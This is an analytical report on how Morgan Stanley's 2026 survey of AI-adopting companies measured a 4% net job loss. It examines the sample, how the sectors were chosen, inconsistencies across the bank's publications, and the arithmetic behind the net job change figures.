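# How Morgan Stanley's 2026 survey of AI-adopting companies measured job losses

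## What Morgan Stanley surveyed and what it has published

In October 2025 the American investment bank Morgan Stanley interviewed 935 company executives online in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and Australia about what artificial intelligence had done to their businesses over the previous 12 months. Their companies had all used AI for at least a year and belonged to five sectors that the bank considered especially open to it: retail and distribution of everyday goods, real estate, transportation, health-care equipment and services, and cars. On average, the executives attributed a net job loss of 4% to AI and reported a productivity gain of 11.5%. British companies reported a net job loss of 8%, the largest of the five countries.

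Morgan Stanley wrote up the survey for its clients and has released only parts of it publicly. Anyone checking the 4% figure has to rely on a news story, a web article, a few pages in a long note about stocks, a podcast, and half a page in a later report about company boards. The headline results match wherever they appear, but many other details differ. The bank appears never to have published the questionnaire, which would resolve most of the differences.

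### Headcount, backfilling and net change

A company's headcount, the number of people it employs, can fall without any dismissals if the company doesn't replace people who resign or retire. Managers call replacing them "backfilling". Eliminating a position is a different decision, in which the company removes the job itself.

Net change is hiring minus both kinds of loss. A company with 200 staff that eliminates 10 jobs, leaves 14 vacated jobs unfilled and hires 16 people ends the year with 192 staff, a net loss of 4%. A company of the same size that eliminates 8 jobs and hires nobody also ends with 192, but with far less upheaval.

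The survey's average looks more like the first company. In Morgan Stanley's public article on the survey, *AI's Impact Accelerates* (2026), executives said that AI had led their companies to eliminate 11% of jobs and leave another 12% unfilled, while new hires came to 18%. These figures give a net loss of 5% rather than 4%, a difference that rounding could explain. About half of the reported losses were jobs left unfilled, and the 4% is what remains after counting new hires, so it is not the share of workers dismissed because of AI.

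Byrd, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping AI's Rate of Change*, a note on AI and the stock market, chart job losses and hires separately for each country. The separate figures help explain Britain's net loss of 8%. British companies eliminated or left unfilled 23% of positions, slightly fewer than the 24% in Germany, Japan and Australia, but their hiring set them apart, at 15% against 20% in Germany. The charts plot a net loss as a positive number, so the −2 for the United States means that American companies reported a net gain of 2%.

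### Which twelve months

The interview date appears in only one of the bank's public documents, *Governance and AI Adoption* (2026), a report by the Morgan Stanley Institute for Sustainable Investing on how company boards oversee AI. The report came out no earlier than July 2026, when the survey results had already been in circulation for half a year.

AlphaWise, Morgan Stanley's survey and data unit, held the interviews in October 2025. The bank sent its clients the full note on 15 January 2026. Bloomberg reported the study on 26 January, in a story that Insurance Journal reprinted. The public article followed on 5 February, the stock-market note on 11 February, and a podcast on 20 February.

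For an executive who answered in October 2025, the last 12 months began around October 2024. The bank's February article referred to "the past 12 months" without giving an interview date, so a reader would naturally have assumed the period ran from February 2025 to February 2026. The four-month gap matters because no AI model released in 2026 affected the answers. The 4% figure describes what companies did with the tools they had in late 2024 and the first nine or ten months of 2025.

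The figure covers only 12 months, so it isn't a running total of AI's effect on these companies either. In the podcast *AI at Work*, Fletcher (2026) said that most of the companies had been adopting AI for more than two years. Any staff cuts or hiring at those companies in their first year with AI fell outside the period that the executives were describing. For a company with just over a year's experience, the 12 months cover nearly all of its time using AI.

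### Who made it, and for whom

Three Morgan Stanley researchers who write for investors appear repeatedly in the bank's publications on the survey. Stephen Byrd is global head of thematic and sustainability research, Michelle Weaver is US thematic and equity strategist, and Rachel Fletcher leads sustainability research in Europe. Bloomberg named Fletcher as one of the study's authors.

AlphaWise serves the same readers. Morgan Stanley launched it in April 2008 to provide customised market research for hedge fund managers and other clients, according to Daily Research News Online's *Banks Add 'Alternative' Research (That's Us)* (2008). Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, WatersTechnology's *Morgan Stanley's AlphaWise Uses Alt Data to Track Coronavirus* reported that AlphaWise still served hedge fund managers through an online portal and by then offered web research and visualisation tools as well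 as surveys.

The survey also grew out of an investment question. In the summer of 2025, the bank had estimated how much companies stood to gain from AI. Morgan Stanley's *AI Could Affect 90% of Occupations*, the public version of that estimate, said that full adoption of AI could bring companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, a net benefit of up to $920 billion a year. The bank followed up by surveying executives in the industries where its researchers saw the most potential value.

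The bank's use of the results reflects this purpose. The February article ends with advice to investors and suggests watching staffing and education companies, which could profit as employers retrain their workers. In the stock-market note, the European strategists among Byrd and colleagues describe AI-related headcount reductions as positive for European shares at this early stage. They were already using changes in staff numbers in their model for ranking sectors. A labour economist would have wanted at least a response rate and a margin of error for the 935 interviews, but the public documents contain neither.

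The note also carries the bank's standard warning that it does business, and seeks to do business, with companies it covers, and that this could affect the objectivity of its research. There is no sign that it shaped the job figures. Morgan Stanley's earlier analysis had pointed to a positive effect on employment, and Byrd said of the finding, "The magnitude of net job loss surprised us." That the result went against the bank's earlier view makes bias a little less likely, but it doesn't show whether the executives had measured their own job changes correctly.

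### What the public documents disclose

The client note of 15 January bears the title *AI Adoption and the Future of Work: Survey Results Highlight Surprising Depth of Impact*. Morgan Stanley distributes such notes to clients through its own research portal, and no public copy seems to exist. The public documents each disclose a different part of the basic design:

| Date (2026) | Document | Countries | Number interviewed | Interview date | Minimum AI use |
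|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 January | Bloomberg story in Insurance Journal | All five | Not given | Not given | One year |
| 5 February | Public article, Morgan Stanley | Four, without the UK | 935 | Not given | One year |
| 11 February | Stock-market note, Byrd and colleagues | All five | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| 20 February | Podcast, Fletcher | All five | Not given | Not given | One year; most over two |
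| July or later | Boards report, Morgan Stanley Institute for Sustainable Investing | All five | 935 | October 2025 | Not given |

The most conspicuous discrepancy is that the bank's public article leaves out the UK, the country with the worst result. It attributes the 935 interviews to executives in the United States, Germany, Japan and Australia. This is almost certainly an editing slip, because the later boards report gives the same total of 935 for all five countries, and the stock-market note, published six days after the article, gives the same 4% as the average of all five. The article's remark that the biggest negative impacts are expected for Europe also fits a sample that includes the UK. If Germany were the only European country, the remark would make little sense as a summary of the survey, since German companies reported a net loss of 4% and Japanese companies 7%.

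The article also lists as a key takeaway that job cuts were more pronounced in larger corporations, citing a 15% loss at firms with 501 to 1,000 employees. But Byrd and colleagues report a net loss of only 5% both at companies with 1,001 to 10,000 employees and at those with more than 10,000, the same as at companies with 250 to 500. Losses peaked sharply in a single size band, so the takeaway should be read with caution. The article is also wrong to say that firms in that band "cut" 15% of positions. They eliminated 11%, left 21% unfilled and hired 17%, for a net loss of 15%.

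The descriptions of junior staff also differ. In the article, Morgan Stanley equates early-career employees with people who have no previous experience, and reports that this group had the most positions eliminated or left unfilled. According to the Bloomberg story in Insurance Journal, British employers were most likely to cut early-career jobs that require two to five years of experience. Both findings could be true, since the first covers all countries and the second only Britain, but "early-career" would then refer to two different groups. The questionnaire would show which experience bands the executives were shown.

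It would also show how the interviewers asked about cause, and not knowing this is a more serious problem. In its public article, the bank says AI adoption "had led to" the elimination of jobs. Fletcher told podcast listeners that AI "contributed to" it. The stock-market note describes the job losses in Australia and Japan as "attributable to AI". These claims differ. A manager who closed a department because sales were falling, and found the decision easier because software could do some of the work, might well say that AI contributed to the closure but might hesitate to say that AI had led to it. Without the original wording, nobody outside the bank and its clients can tell which of the two the 4% measures.

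### Surveys that are easy to mistake for this one

The "Survey Methodology" pages in the stock-market note describe a survey of Morgan Stanley's own analysts, not the survey of executives whose questionnaire is missing. At the end of 2025, Morgan Stanley asked the analysts to classify the roughly 3,600 stocks they follow. One question was whether AI would increase, reduce or leave unchanged each company's workforce over the *next* 12 to 24 months. The analysts expected reductions at 37% of European companies. That figure is a forecast by outsiders and counts companies, whereas the 4% counts jobs and comes from executives who were looking back. The note's sourcing is confusing because two charts of the analysts' forecasts credit AlphaWise as a source, while other charts of the same forecasts credit only Morgan Stanley Research.

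AlphaWise held a second set of 808 executive interviews in April 2026, in other industries. Morgan Stanley calls the October interviews "Wave 1" and the April interviews "Wave 2", according to Pound Sterling Live's *Bank of England Faces Mounting AI-induced Labour Shock*. Press reports from May 2026 onwards that mention Morgan Stanley's AI jobs survey may be referring to either wave.

Some accounts of the survey do not match what the bank has published. Digital Applied's *4% Net Workforce Reduction* (2026), a blog post from a firm that sells advice on AI and staffing, attributes the 4% to a Morgan Stanley survey of 1,200 organisations in six sectors, including financial services and manufacturing. None of the bank's public documents describes such a sample. The post describes companies with at least 500 employees, whereas the bank's published results include a group with fewer than 50. It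 calculates the 4% from job losses of 8.3% and additions of 4.3%, both far below the bank's own figures. It also gives the survey period as the 12 months to the end of the first quarter of 2026, but the post is dated 8 March, more than three weeks before that quarter ended. Its more detailed numbers, such as a 38% rise in AI governance roles, do not appear in the bank's public documents either, so there is no basis for citing them as Morgan Stanley's.

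## How the sectors, companies and executives were chosen

Morgan Stanley chose the survey's five sectors because its researchers expected AI to benefit them, and it has explained how it valued the benefits in each. It has published much less about how it found the companies and the people who answered the survey for them.

### The $920 billion estimate

The choice of sectors comes from Morgan Stanley's August 2025 "Future of Work" analysis, which also produced the $920 billion estimate. The bank expects $490 billion of that to come from software agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little human oversight, and $430 billion from "embodied AI", such as humanoid robots.

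The most detailed public account of the method is valley.town's *AI Adoption and the Future of Work*, an unofficial Korean summary of a presentation Morgan Stanley made for clients. It may contain mistakes, but its totals match those the bank has published.

For software agents, the analysts started from the Anthropic Economic Index, a study by the AI company Anthropic of what people use its chatbot Claude for. Anthropic's software sorted about a million conversations and matched each one to the closest of roughly 20,000 work tasks in O\*NET, a database run by the US Department of Labor. O\*NET links tasks to occupations, so the matches show which occupations include work that people already give to AI. Morgan Stanley then estimated the mix of occupations at each S&P 500 company from its job advertisements and from the opinions of the bank's own stock analysts. Pay for each occupation came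 from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The last step was a multiplication:

*yearly benefit = average share of work that AI could automate × number of employees × median pay*

The analysts used the same formula for robots, but took the list of occupations that robots could automate from the bank's earlier research on humanoids. To allow for costs, they assumed that software agents would cost 5% of the benefit they brought and that a robot would cost $5 an hour, compared with an average of $36 for an American factory worker.

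Job advertisements are a weak guide to who works at a company. A supermarket that loses cashiers every few months advertises for them constantly, but it never advertises the jobs its long-serving accountants hold. *The AI revolution will cut nearly $1 trillion a year* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that the bank also lacked the data to analyse about a tenth of the S&P 500.

The result is the value of working time that AI could take over, not a forecast of job cuts. "In some cases, adopting AI will result in headcount reductions," Stephen Byrd said in Axios' *AI could save firms nearly $1 trillion a year, study finds* (2025), while in others employees would move to more valuable work. Two sectors with the same estimated benefit could therefore have very different changes in staff.

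### Why thin profits put a sector near the top

To compare sectors, the bank divided each sector's estimated benefit by the pre-tax earnings analysts expected for it in 2026. The ratio was about 28% for the S&P 500 and more than 100% for consumer staples distribution and retail, real estate management and development, and transportation.

Dividing by earnings lifts sectors that have large payrolls and small profits. Two invented companies show the effect:

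| | Grocery chain | Chip designer |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Median pay | $40,000 | $150,000 |
| Share of work AI could automate | 25% | 40% |
| Benefit before costs | $100 million | $120 million |
| Benefit after a 5% software cost | $95 million | $114 million |
| Pre-tax earnings | $80 million | $1.2 billion |
| Benefit as a share of earnings | 119% | 9.5% |

AI could do a larger share of the chip designer's work and would save it more money. The grocery chain still ranks far higher because its profit is so small.

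The bank's totals suggest how strong this effect is. Lichtenberg reported that $920 billion equals 28% of the index's expected earnings and 41% of its companies' total pay. Total pay is therefore about two-thirds of expected earnings. If AI could save the same 41% of pay in a given sector, the benefit would exceed 100% of earnings only if pay were more than about 2.4 times earnings.

Byrd said in the Morgan Stanley podcast *Future of Work* (2025) that the analysis ranked labour-intensive businesses with low profit per employee highest. He had expected high-tech sectors and his own industry, finance, to lead. High-tech companies had some of the lowest figures because they earn so much per employee that savings on pay make little difference to them.

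This measure suits investors, who want to know how much AI could add to profits, but it is less suited to choosing where to look for job losses. A sector also rises in the ranking when its expected profits fall, even if its work hasn't changed. Companies with thin profits have good reason to cut staff whether or not they use AI, which makes it harder to tell which job losses AI caused.

### From the ranking to the survey

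The survey's sectors closely match the top five, though no public document from the bank states that it simply took those. *Morgan Stanley sees $13T+ long-term value from AI adoption in S&P 500* (2025), a news report on Investing.com, lists health care equipment and services alongside the three leaders as the sectors with the highest potential. Lichtenberg adds cars and then professional services. The first five sectors he names are the five in the survey.

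The Morgan Stanley Institute for Sustainable Investing describes the selection more loosely. It discusses the October 2025 and April 2026 interviews together and gives two reasons for choosing their ten industry groups: analysts' views on which industries would benefit most from AI, and strong investor interest in AI's effect on employment. The 2025 ranking is enough to explain the October list, but the April interviews included semiconductors and technology hardware, which had ranked near the bottom, so investor interest probably decided those two.

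Morgan Stanley's 2025 ranking measured the benefit of AI at full adoption, which Byrd said would probably take many years to reach, although the bank's February article on the survey describes the five sectors as the ones most likely to feel "significant near-term impacts" from AI. Almost half of the $920 billion depends on robots. The bank bases its case for transportation on delivery drones and sidewalk robots, and its case for real estate partly on humanoids that help buyers, renters and hotel guests. Few of the executives interviewed in October 2025 can have had such machines at work during the previous 12 months. A high rank was therefore no reason to expect large job losses yet, and real estate companies reported a small net gain in jobs.

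The ranking was also based on large US companies and US pay, whereas the survey covered Britain, Germany, Japan and Australia as well as the US, and included companies with fewer than 50 employees. The bank has published no equivalent ranking for the other four countries.

### What the five sectors contain

The sector names come from the Global Industry Classification Standard (GICS), which the index companies MSCI and S&P Dow Jones Indices use to sort companies for investors. It has four levels: 11 sectors, 25 industry groups, 74 industries and 163 sub-industries. Morgan Stanley's five "sectors" are industry groups, the second level, and are narrower than the everyday meanings of their names. The definitions below follow MSCI's *Global Industry Classification Standard (GICS®) Methodology* (2026).

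| Industry group | What it contains | Related businesses that belong elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer staples distribution and retail | Supermarkets, pharmacies, food wholesalers, hypermarkets, online shops selling mostly everyday goods | Food manufacturers; clothing, electronics and department stores |
| Real estate management and development | Developers, property operating companies, real estate services | Real estate investment trusts; homebuilders |
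| Transportation | Airlines, railways, shipping, road haulage, couriers, buses, taxis and ride sharing, car rental, airports, ports, toll roads | Cruise lines; oil and gas shipping |
| Health care equipment and services | Makers of medical devices and supplies, distributors, hospitals, nursing homes, laboratories, managed-care health plans, health care software | Drug and biotechnology companies |
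| Automobiles and components | Makers of cars, light trucks, motorcycles, parts and tyres | Car dealers; makers of heavy trucks |

The health care group includes equipment makers, hospitals and nursing homes, and nurses and carers make up much of the workforce in the last two. The Bloomberg story in Insurance Journal shortened the group's name to "health-care equipment", which could mislead readers into thinking it covers only factories making products such as scanners and syringes. In Britain the National Health Service runs most hospitals, and Morgan Stanley has not disclosed whether public bodies could take part in the survey.

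Insurance Journal's label, "consumer staples and retail", is by contrast misleadingly broad, because it seems to include every shop and the manufacturers of food and soap. The industry group excludes those manufacturers and most shops that sell anything other than food, medicines and household basics.

GICS also fits small companies poorly. MSCI and S&P Dow Jones Indices normally assign a company's code according to the activity that brings in more than 60% of its revenue, but they only classify companies that have issued shares or, in MSCI's case, bonds. Few companies with fewer than 50 employees have issued either, so someone, possibly AlphaWise or the executives themselves, had to decide which group each belonged to. AlphaWise and the executives might have classified a mixed business differently from each other. For example, a company that owns a warehouse, rents out half of it and runs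 delivery vans from the rest could count as real estate or transportation.

### The bank's economists measure exposure differently

Three months after the public article on the survey, the bank's economists used another method to decide which parts of the economy AI was likely to affect. Gapen, Coffin and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Economic Transition*, sorted American occupations with an index that Felten and co-authors published in 2021. The index scores an occupation by how closely its tasks match what AI can do or may soon be able to do, and doesn't take payrolls or profits into account. Michelle Weaver, one of the researchers who presented the survey, also worked on the economists' note.

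The economists put 119 occupations in a low-exposure group, 237 in a medium group and 118 in a high group. Exposure rises with pay and education. Median income is $46,390 in the low group and $96,690 in the high group, and the share of workers with at least a bachelor's degree is 11% in the low group and 67% in the high group. The economists also list the most exposed industries within each group. The low group's list includes motor vehicle manufacturing, food manufacturing and building contractors, and the medium group's includes real estate and specialty hospitals. The high group's examples include accounting, legal services, securities trading and insurance brokerage, and none of these four belongs to the survey's five sectors.

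The car industry can rank low in the Felten index and high in the 2025 analysis. Its Felten score is low because car plants employ many people in physical work that today's software can't do. The 2025 analysis counted some of that work as work robots could take over, and the industry's earnings also affected its rank. Neither measure records how much AI a company uses.

Car companies reported the largest net job loss of the five sectors. This is consistent with the bank's 2025 ranking but more surprising under the economists' grouping, which gives more reason to consider explanations besides AI. Fletcher said the losses in Europe might reflect persistently weak car sales as well as cost cutting driven by AI.

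The chosen sectors also left out many of the employers people have in mind when they discuss AI and office work. Insurance Journal reported the British result alongside a 37% fall since 2022 in vacancies for jobs that AI is likely to affect, such as software development and consulting. The October interviews covered no software companies or consultancies, so developers could appear in the results only if they worked for another kind of company, such as a supermarket chain.

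### At least a year of AI use

To qualify for the survey, a company had to have used AI for at least a year, but the bank's public documents do not define what counted as use. One manager could honestly answer yes because the marketing department had a few ChatGPT subscriptions, and another because their haulage company had installed route-planning software in 2015, which engineers would also call AI.

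How unusual the surveyed companies were depends on how Morgan Stanley defined AI adoption. *Firm Data on AI* (2026) found that 69% of businesses were using AI, in surveys that central banks and a university ran in four countries around the end of 2025. If Morgan Stanley counted any use as adoption, it may have excluded only the newest adopters and the third or so of businesses that didn't use AI. If it required AI to be part of daily operations, it may have excluded most companies. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, describe adoption among the companies whose executives they surveyed as "widespread but shallow at most firms", mainly in the form of subscriptions. A strict definition would have excluded many such companies.

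The date a company adopted AI is just as uncertain. Staff often begin using chatbots before management approves them, and a company can run a small trial for a year before changing how anyone works. The same company could have six months' or three years' experience with AI, depending on which moment the executive counted as the start. The bank has not disclosed whether it gave executives a definition.

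### Who answered for each company

In the February article, the bank describes the 935 respondents as "corporate executives". The Institute for Sustainable Investing describes the 808 people interviewed in April 2026 more specifically, as C-suite professionals (those in a company's most senior posts, such as chief executive or chief financial officer) with detailed knowledge of their company's AI strategy and how it was being put into practice. It says this work builds on the earlier October interviews, but does not repeat the description for them. AlphaWise may well have applied the same standard both times, but the bank has not confirmed it, so readers cannot assume that the stricter description fits the respondents behind the 4% figure.

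The Institute disclosed more about another survey in the same report, of 200 executives on AI oversight. To qualify, executives had to make decisions on their company's AI governance strategy or know it thoroughly, and their companies had to have more than $100 million in revenue. The Institute gave no such criteria for the October interviews.

A respondent's job matters because the survey asked about both AI tools and unfilled vacancies. A chief technology officer should know which AI tools the company uses but may have only a rough idea of how many vacancies it left unfilled, while a head of personnel is likely to know more about the vacancies than the tools. At a company with 30 employees, one person could easily know both. At a multinational with 50,000, a British executive might answer for the British business or for the whole group, and the published material doesn't specify which respondents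 were meant to use.

The number of companies is also uncertain. Workplace Insight's *Artificial intelligence appears to cut more jobs than it creates* refers to responses from nearly 1,000 companies, but Morgan Stanley counts executives and interviews, not companies. The survey covered 935 companies if AlphaWise interviewed only one executive from each, and fewer if it interviewed more than one from some. In that case, a company with three respondents would have counted three times in the averages.

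The bank has not disclosed how AlphaWise found the executives either. Research firms often recruit business people for online surveys from panels of volunteers paid for each questionnaire. This is quick, but people who sign up may differ from those who don't, and the payment gives them a reason to claim whatever experience the survey requires. Firms can also contact executives from a list of companies. Some will ignore the invitation, and those with a striking story about AI may be the most likely to accept. A response rate would show how large that problem could be.

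The bank also hasn't published any quotas, the fixed numbers of interviews that a survey sets for each country, sector or company size. Without quotas, the mix of companies in the sample depends on who happened to answer. If German car makers were easier to reach than German supermarkets, for example, the German average would give car makers too much weight.

### Is it the worst case?

Byrd said that the results "likely represent the worst-case scenario" for AI's effect on workforces. Fletcher said they were probably "the most significant downside case" because the companies surveyed had experience with AI. Companies that have never used AI can't have replaced anyone with it, and recent adopters have had little time to reorganise. An average across all companies should therefore show smaller job losses.

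That is plausible as a comparison between companies at the same moment. But it doesn't put an upper limit on future losses, and Byrd himself described the data as an early warning because AI was still improving rapidly. There are also several reasons to doubt that this was the worst case even during the survey period.

Companies that adopt AI early may be growing faster or have better managers than others, and the hiring that comes with growth would hide some of the jobs that AI removed. Adoption can also eliminate jobs at companies outside the survey. Suppose a supermarket chain uses AI to cut its prices and wins customers from a rival that doesn't use AI. The chain hires and the rival lays people off, but only the chain qualifies for the survey. The chain might also replace an outside call centre with software, which would eliminate jobs at the call centre but leave the chain's own headcount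 unchanged.

Calling the result a worst case assumes that AI was affecting employment most in these five sectors, which the 2025 ranking could not establish. By the economists' measure, the work most exposed to AI was in finance, law and accounting. The companies interviewed in April 2026, which included banks and professional services firms, reported a slightly larger net job loss than the October group.

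Morgan Stanley probably already has the data to test part of its explanation. Fletcher's remark that most companies had used AI for more than two years implies that the survey recorded how long each had used it. If net losses were larger at those companies than at companies with only one or two years of use, that would support the idea that losses grow with experience. If they were the same or smaller, that would weaken the argument that the result is a worst case. The bank's public documents don't include this comparison.

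### Why 8% does not mean 8% of British jobs

The British result has been reported as if it applied to the whole country. Insurance Journal attributed the 8% to "British companies" and explained which companies the survey covered, but the next day the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak (2026) wrote that AI had caused "a net loss of 8% of jobs in the United Kingdom". It mentioned the five sectors and the one-year minimum only in its next paragraph.

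Britain has roughly 30 million payrolled employees, so an 8% loss would be about 2.4 million jobs. The Office for National Statistics reported in April 2026 that the number had fallen by 74,000 over the year, or about a quarter of 1%, according to Pound Sterling Live. Unemployment in the same figures was 4.9% of the workforce. If 8% of employees had lost their jobs and found no other work, they would have outnumbered everyone then unemployed.

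These statistics show that Britain did not lose 8% of its jobs. The survey answers could still be accurate, because the statistics cover the whole economy and only partly overlap with the 12 months that the executives described.

Turning the survey result into a national figure would require knowing what share of British employees work for companies that meet all the survey's conditions. If the share were 10%, an invented number, and these companies really did lose 8% of their jobs, the loss would be 0.8% of all British jobs, or about 240,000. That is still more than three times the fall in the official figures, so other employers would have had to add jobs over the same period. Some of them might have hired people who had left the AI-using companies.

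Even this calculation assumes that the British executives who answered were typical of all who could have qualified, and that the 8% is a share of all the jobs at their companies combined. It would not be that share if it were an average that gave a company with 40 employees the same weight as one with 40,000.

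## How net job change was defined and calculated

The 4% is the result of a short sum:

*net job change = new hires − positions eliminated − positions not backfilled*

Morgan Stanley gives all three terms as percentages but has not publicly defined any of them. The closest thing to a definition is a chart title in the stock-market note, where Byrd and colleagues break down the 4% as "11% eliminated + 12% not backfilled, net of 18% new hire volume".

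### Why the parts add up to 5%

A company that started the year with 1,000 jobs and matched the published averages would eliminate 110 jobs, leave 120 unfilled and hire 180 people, ending the year with 950. That is a net loss of 5%, one percentage point more than Morgan Stanley reports.

The bank publishes only whole numbers, so rounding could explain why it reports a net loss of 4% when its published figures give 5%. For example, averages of 10.8%, 11.9% and 18.3% would round to 11%, 12% and 18%, but 10.8 + 11.9 − 18.3 = 4.4, which rounds to 4. The published figures are compatible with any net loss from 3.5% to 6.5%, so 4% is possible, though near the bottom of the range.

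Other results in the note suggest that the bank subtracts first and rounds afterwards. For companies with 1,001 to 10,000 employees, Byrd and colleagues chart losses of 24%, new hires of 20% and a net loss of 5%. For companies with 50 to 249 employees, losses and hires are both 17%, yet the net loss is 1%. Subtracting the rounded figures would give net losses of 4% and zero. For the April 2026 interviews, the rounded figures do match the published result. Pound Sterling Live reports 12% eliminated, 15% not backfilled and 22% new hires, which gives the 5% net loss that the bank published.

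### A percentage of what?

The worked example assumes that each percentage is a share of the jobs a company had at the start of the year, but the bank's chart suggests that this is wrong.

The formula uses three of the seven answers shown in the chart. Averaged across all countries, executives reported that 11% of positions had been eliminated, 12% had not been backfilled and 18% were new hires. The other four answers were retrained (27%), redeployed (16%), no change (15%) and "other" (2%). The seven figures add up to 101% because of rounding.

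If these were shares of the jobs at the start of the year, the six answers other than new hires would add up to 100%, but they add up to only 83%. The bank also splits the answers by company size, and in each of the six size bands the bars reach about 100% only with new hires included. It seems that either executives divided 100% among the seven answers or the bank rescaled their answers afterwards.

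The percentages would then be shares of all jobs that existed at any point in the year, including those that disappeared and those that were new. Out of 1,000 such jobs, 180 are new, so the company started with 820. A net loss of 44 jobs is 4.4% of 1,000 but 5.4% of 820. Allowing for rounding, the published 4% would mean that companies lost between 4.2% and 5.5% of the jobs they started with. The correction is small for the overall average but larger where the changes were bigger. At companies with 501 to 1,000 employees, the published 15% would become about 18%.

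The 15% of positions with no change are a harder problem. If the answers cover whole workforces, more than four-fifths of the jobs that existed at the start of the year disappeared or changed within 12 months. At companies with 501 to 1,000 employees, only 6% of positions stayed the same. The survey covered supermarkets, hauliers and hospitals, which employ many shelf stackers, drivers and nurses. Baslandze and colleagues also found that AI adoption at most firms was still shallow. It is hard to believe that AI had reached so many of these jobs by October 2025.

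Executives may have included retraining and staff moves that had little to do with AI. Or they may have described only the parts of the company where people were using AI, in which case the 4% would be a share of a much smaller number. If AI had reached 300 jobs at a company with 1,000, a net loss of 4% would be 12 jobs, or 1.2% of the workforce. The bank's phrase "11% of jobs" doesn't suggest such a restriction, but the wording of the survey question would settle it. Some executives may also have estimated the percentages without checking any records.

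### Britain's missing hires

In their country figures, Byrd and colleagues combine eliminated jobs with jobs left unfilled. The last column below converts the bank's net figure into an approximate share of starting jobs, assuming the 100% includes new hires.

| Country | Eliminated or not backfilled | New hires | Net change, as published | Net change as a share of starting jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
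| United Kingdom | 23% | 15% | −8% | about −9% |
| Japan | 24% | 17% | −7% | about −8% |
| Germany | 24% | 20% | −4% | about −5% |
| Australia | 24% | 20% | −4% | about −5% |
| United States | 17% | 19% | +2% | about +2% |
| All five | 23% | 18% | −4% | about −5% |

Morgan Stanley's note puts Australia's net job loss at 4% in both its chart and its text, though some accounts of the survey say 2%. The losses and hires reported in ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI as a "license to reduce headcount"* also give a net loss of 4%.

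If British companies had hired at the German rate of 20%, their net loss would have been 3%, smaller than Germany's. Fletcher also said low hiring was the main reason for the British result.

Low hiring explains why Britain did worse than Germany, Australia and Japan, but most of its ten-point gap with the United States in net job change comes from job losses. American companies eliminated or left unfilled 17% of positions, compared with 23% in Britain, which accounts for six of the ten points. Hiring accounts for the other four. The US is the outlier on losses, since the other four countries are within a point of each other.

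Fletcher also mentioned a high level of unfilled posts in Britain. The public charts don't separate Britain's eliminated jobs from its unfilled ones, so her remark supports only a rough estimate. If British companies left more than the average 12% of positions unfilled and lost 23% in total, they eliminated about 11% or less. Britain may therefore have had the worst net result without an unusual number of outright job cuts.

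### Empty posts and dismissed workers

When a company leaves a post unfilled, potential applicants lose out because they never see it advertised. Companies can shrink this way without paying redundancy or attracting bad publicity.

About half of the job losses across the five countries were unfilled posts, but press coverage has blurred the difference between these and dismissals. ITPro wrote that British companies "saw 23% of jobs lost" and that higher productivity might be little comfort to "those already laid off". A reader could easily conclude from this that nearly a quarter of the staff had been laid off.

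The 11% figure covers eliminated jobs, which may include jobs that were already vacant and jobs whose holders moved to other roles. If the answers are accurate and cover whole workforces, 11% is closer to an upper limit on AI-related dismissals than to an estimate of them.

An unfilled post may also be only temporarily vacant. Suppose a warehouse manager resigned in September 2025 and the company took until December to find a successor. An executive answering in October could truthfully have reported the post as not backfilled. So could an executive who had already decided to manage without a warehouse manager, though only that company would have eliminated a job. The question presumably asked about posts left unfilled because of AI, which should have excluded most ordinary delays, but a company that has frozen recruitment while it tries out new software may not know yet whether it will fill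 its vacant posts.

### Hired because of AI, or just hired?

New hires are the largest of the three terms and the least clear. The 18% could cover only people companies hired because of AI, such as engineers to run a new ordering system or drivers to deliver the extra orders it brought in. It could also cover everyone the companies hired that year.

Most of the bank's wording suggests that it counted hires caused by AI. In its public article, Morgan Stanley says that US companies did "more hiring due to AI than roles eliminated or not backfilled". Fletcher attributed the American gain to "AI related hiring". The Bloomberg story in Insurance Journal, written by reporters who had seen the study, says British firms were much less likely than others to increase hiring because of AI. The note also attributes net losses in Australia and Japan to AI, which makes sense only if the hires were attributable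 to AI too.

However, some evidence suggests that the 18% for new hires included people hired for reasons other than AI. The charts label the category just "New Hires". When the bank explains the calculation, it attributes the eliminated and unfilled jobs to AI adoption but gives no cause for the new hires that partially offset them. Morgan Stanley also calls the 4% a "net decline in headcount", which would be accurate only if the 18% included people hired for other reasons.

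The size of the 18% figure is another reason to doubt that it counts only hires caused by AI. It would mean that the average company hired 180 people because of AI for every 1,000 jobs in one year, in industries such as food retail and haulage. A rate of 18% would be unremarkable for all recruitment. The bank probably meant to ask about hires caused by AI, but an executive who saw "new hires" in a list of answers could easily have given the company's ordinary recruitment.

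The meaning of the 4% depends on which hires the 18% covers. If it covers only hires caused by AI, the 4% is the executives' estimate of AI's net effect, and total headcount could have risen or fallen. Suppose AI eliminated 50 more jobs than it created at the company with 1,000 jobs, and the company also hired 60 people that year to work at a new depot. Its headcount would have risen to 1,010.

If the 18% covers all hiring, the calculation offsets jobs that AI removed with hires that may have had nothing to do with AI, and would greatly understate AI's net effect. The table uses the rounded averages, so it starts from 5%.

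| Share of new hires caused by AI | New hires caused by AI | Net effect of AI on jobs |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18% | −5% |
| Three-quarters | 13.5% | −9.5% |
| Half | 9% | −14% |
| None | 0% | −23% |

The American gain is especially fragile because US companies hired 19% and lost 17%. If AI had nothing to do with just over a tenth of those hires, its net effect on American jobs would be zero. Low hiring in Britain would mean that companies there had found fewer new uses for people alongside AI only if AI was the cause, since low hiring in general could reflect a weak economy.

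Counting all hires would cause another error, because it would include people who replaced leavers. If 150 people resign from a company with 1,000 staff, and it replaces 100 of them but leaves 50 posts empty because software now does the work, its staff falls by 5% to 950. But if an executive reports 100 new hires and 50 posts not backfilled, the bank calculates a net gain of 5%. The formula subtracts only the departures that the company didn't replace, so it gives the right answer only if the hires also exclude replacements. This misunderstanding would matter most in shops, warehouses and care homes, which replace leavers all year round.

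### Cases the formula handles badly

Many job changes don't fit neatly under one of the seven answers, but this doesn't always distort the net figure. If an accounts clerk leaves and the company hires a data analyst instead, one executive might report a post not backfilled and a new hire, while another might see the analyst as the clerk's replacement and report nothing. The net change is zero either way, but a country where executives tend to answer the first way will appear to have more job losses and more hiring.

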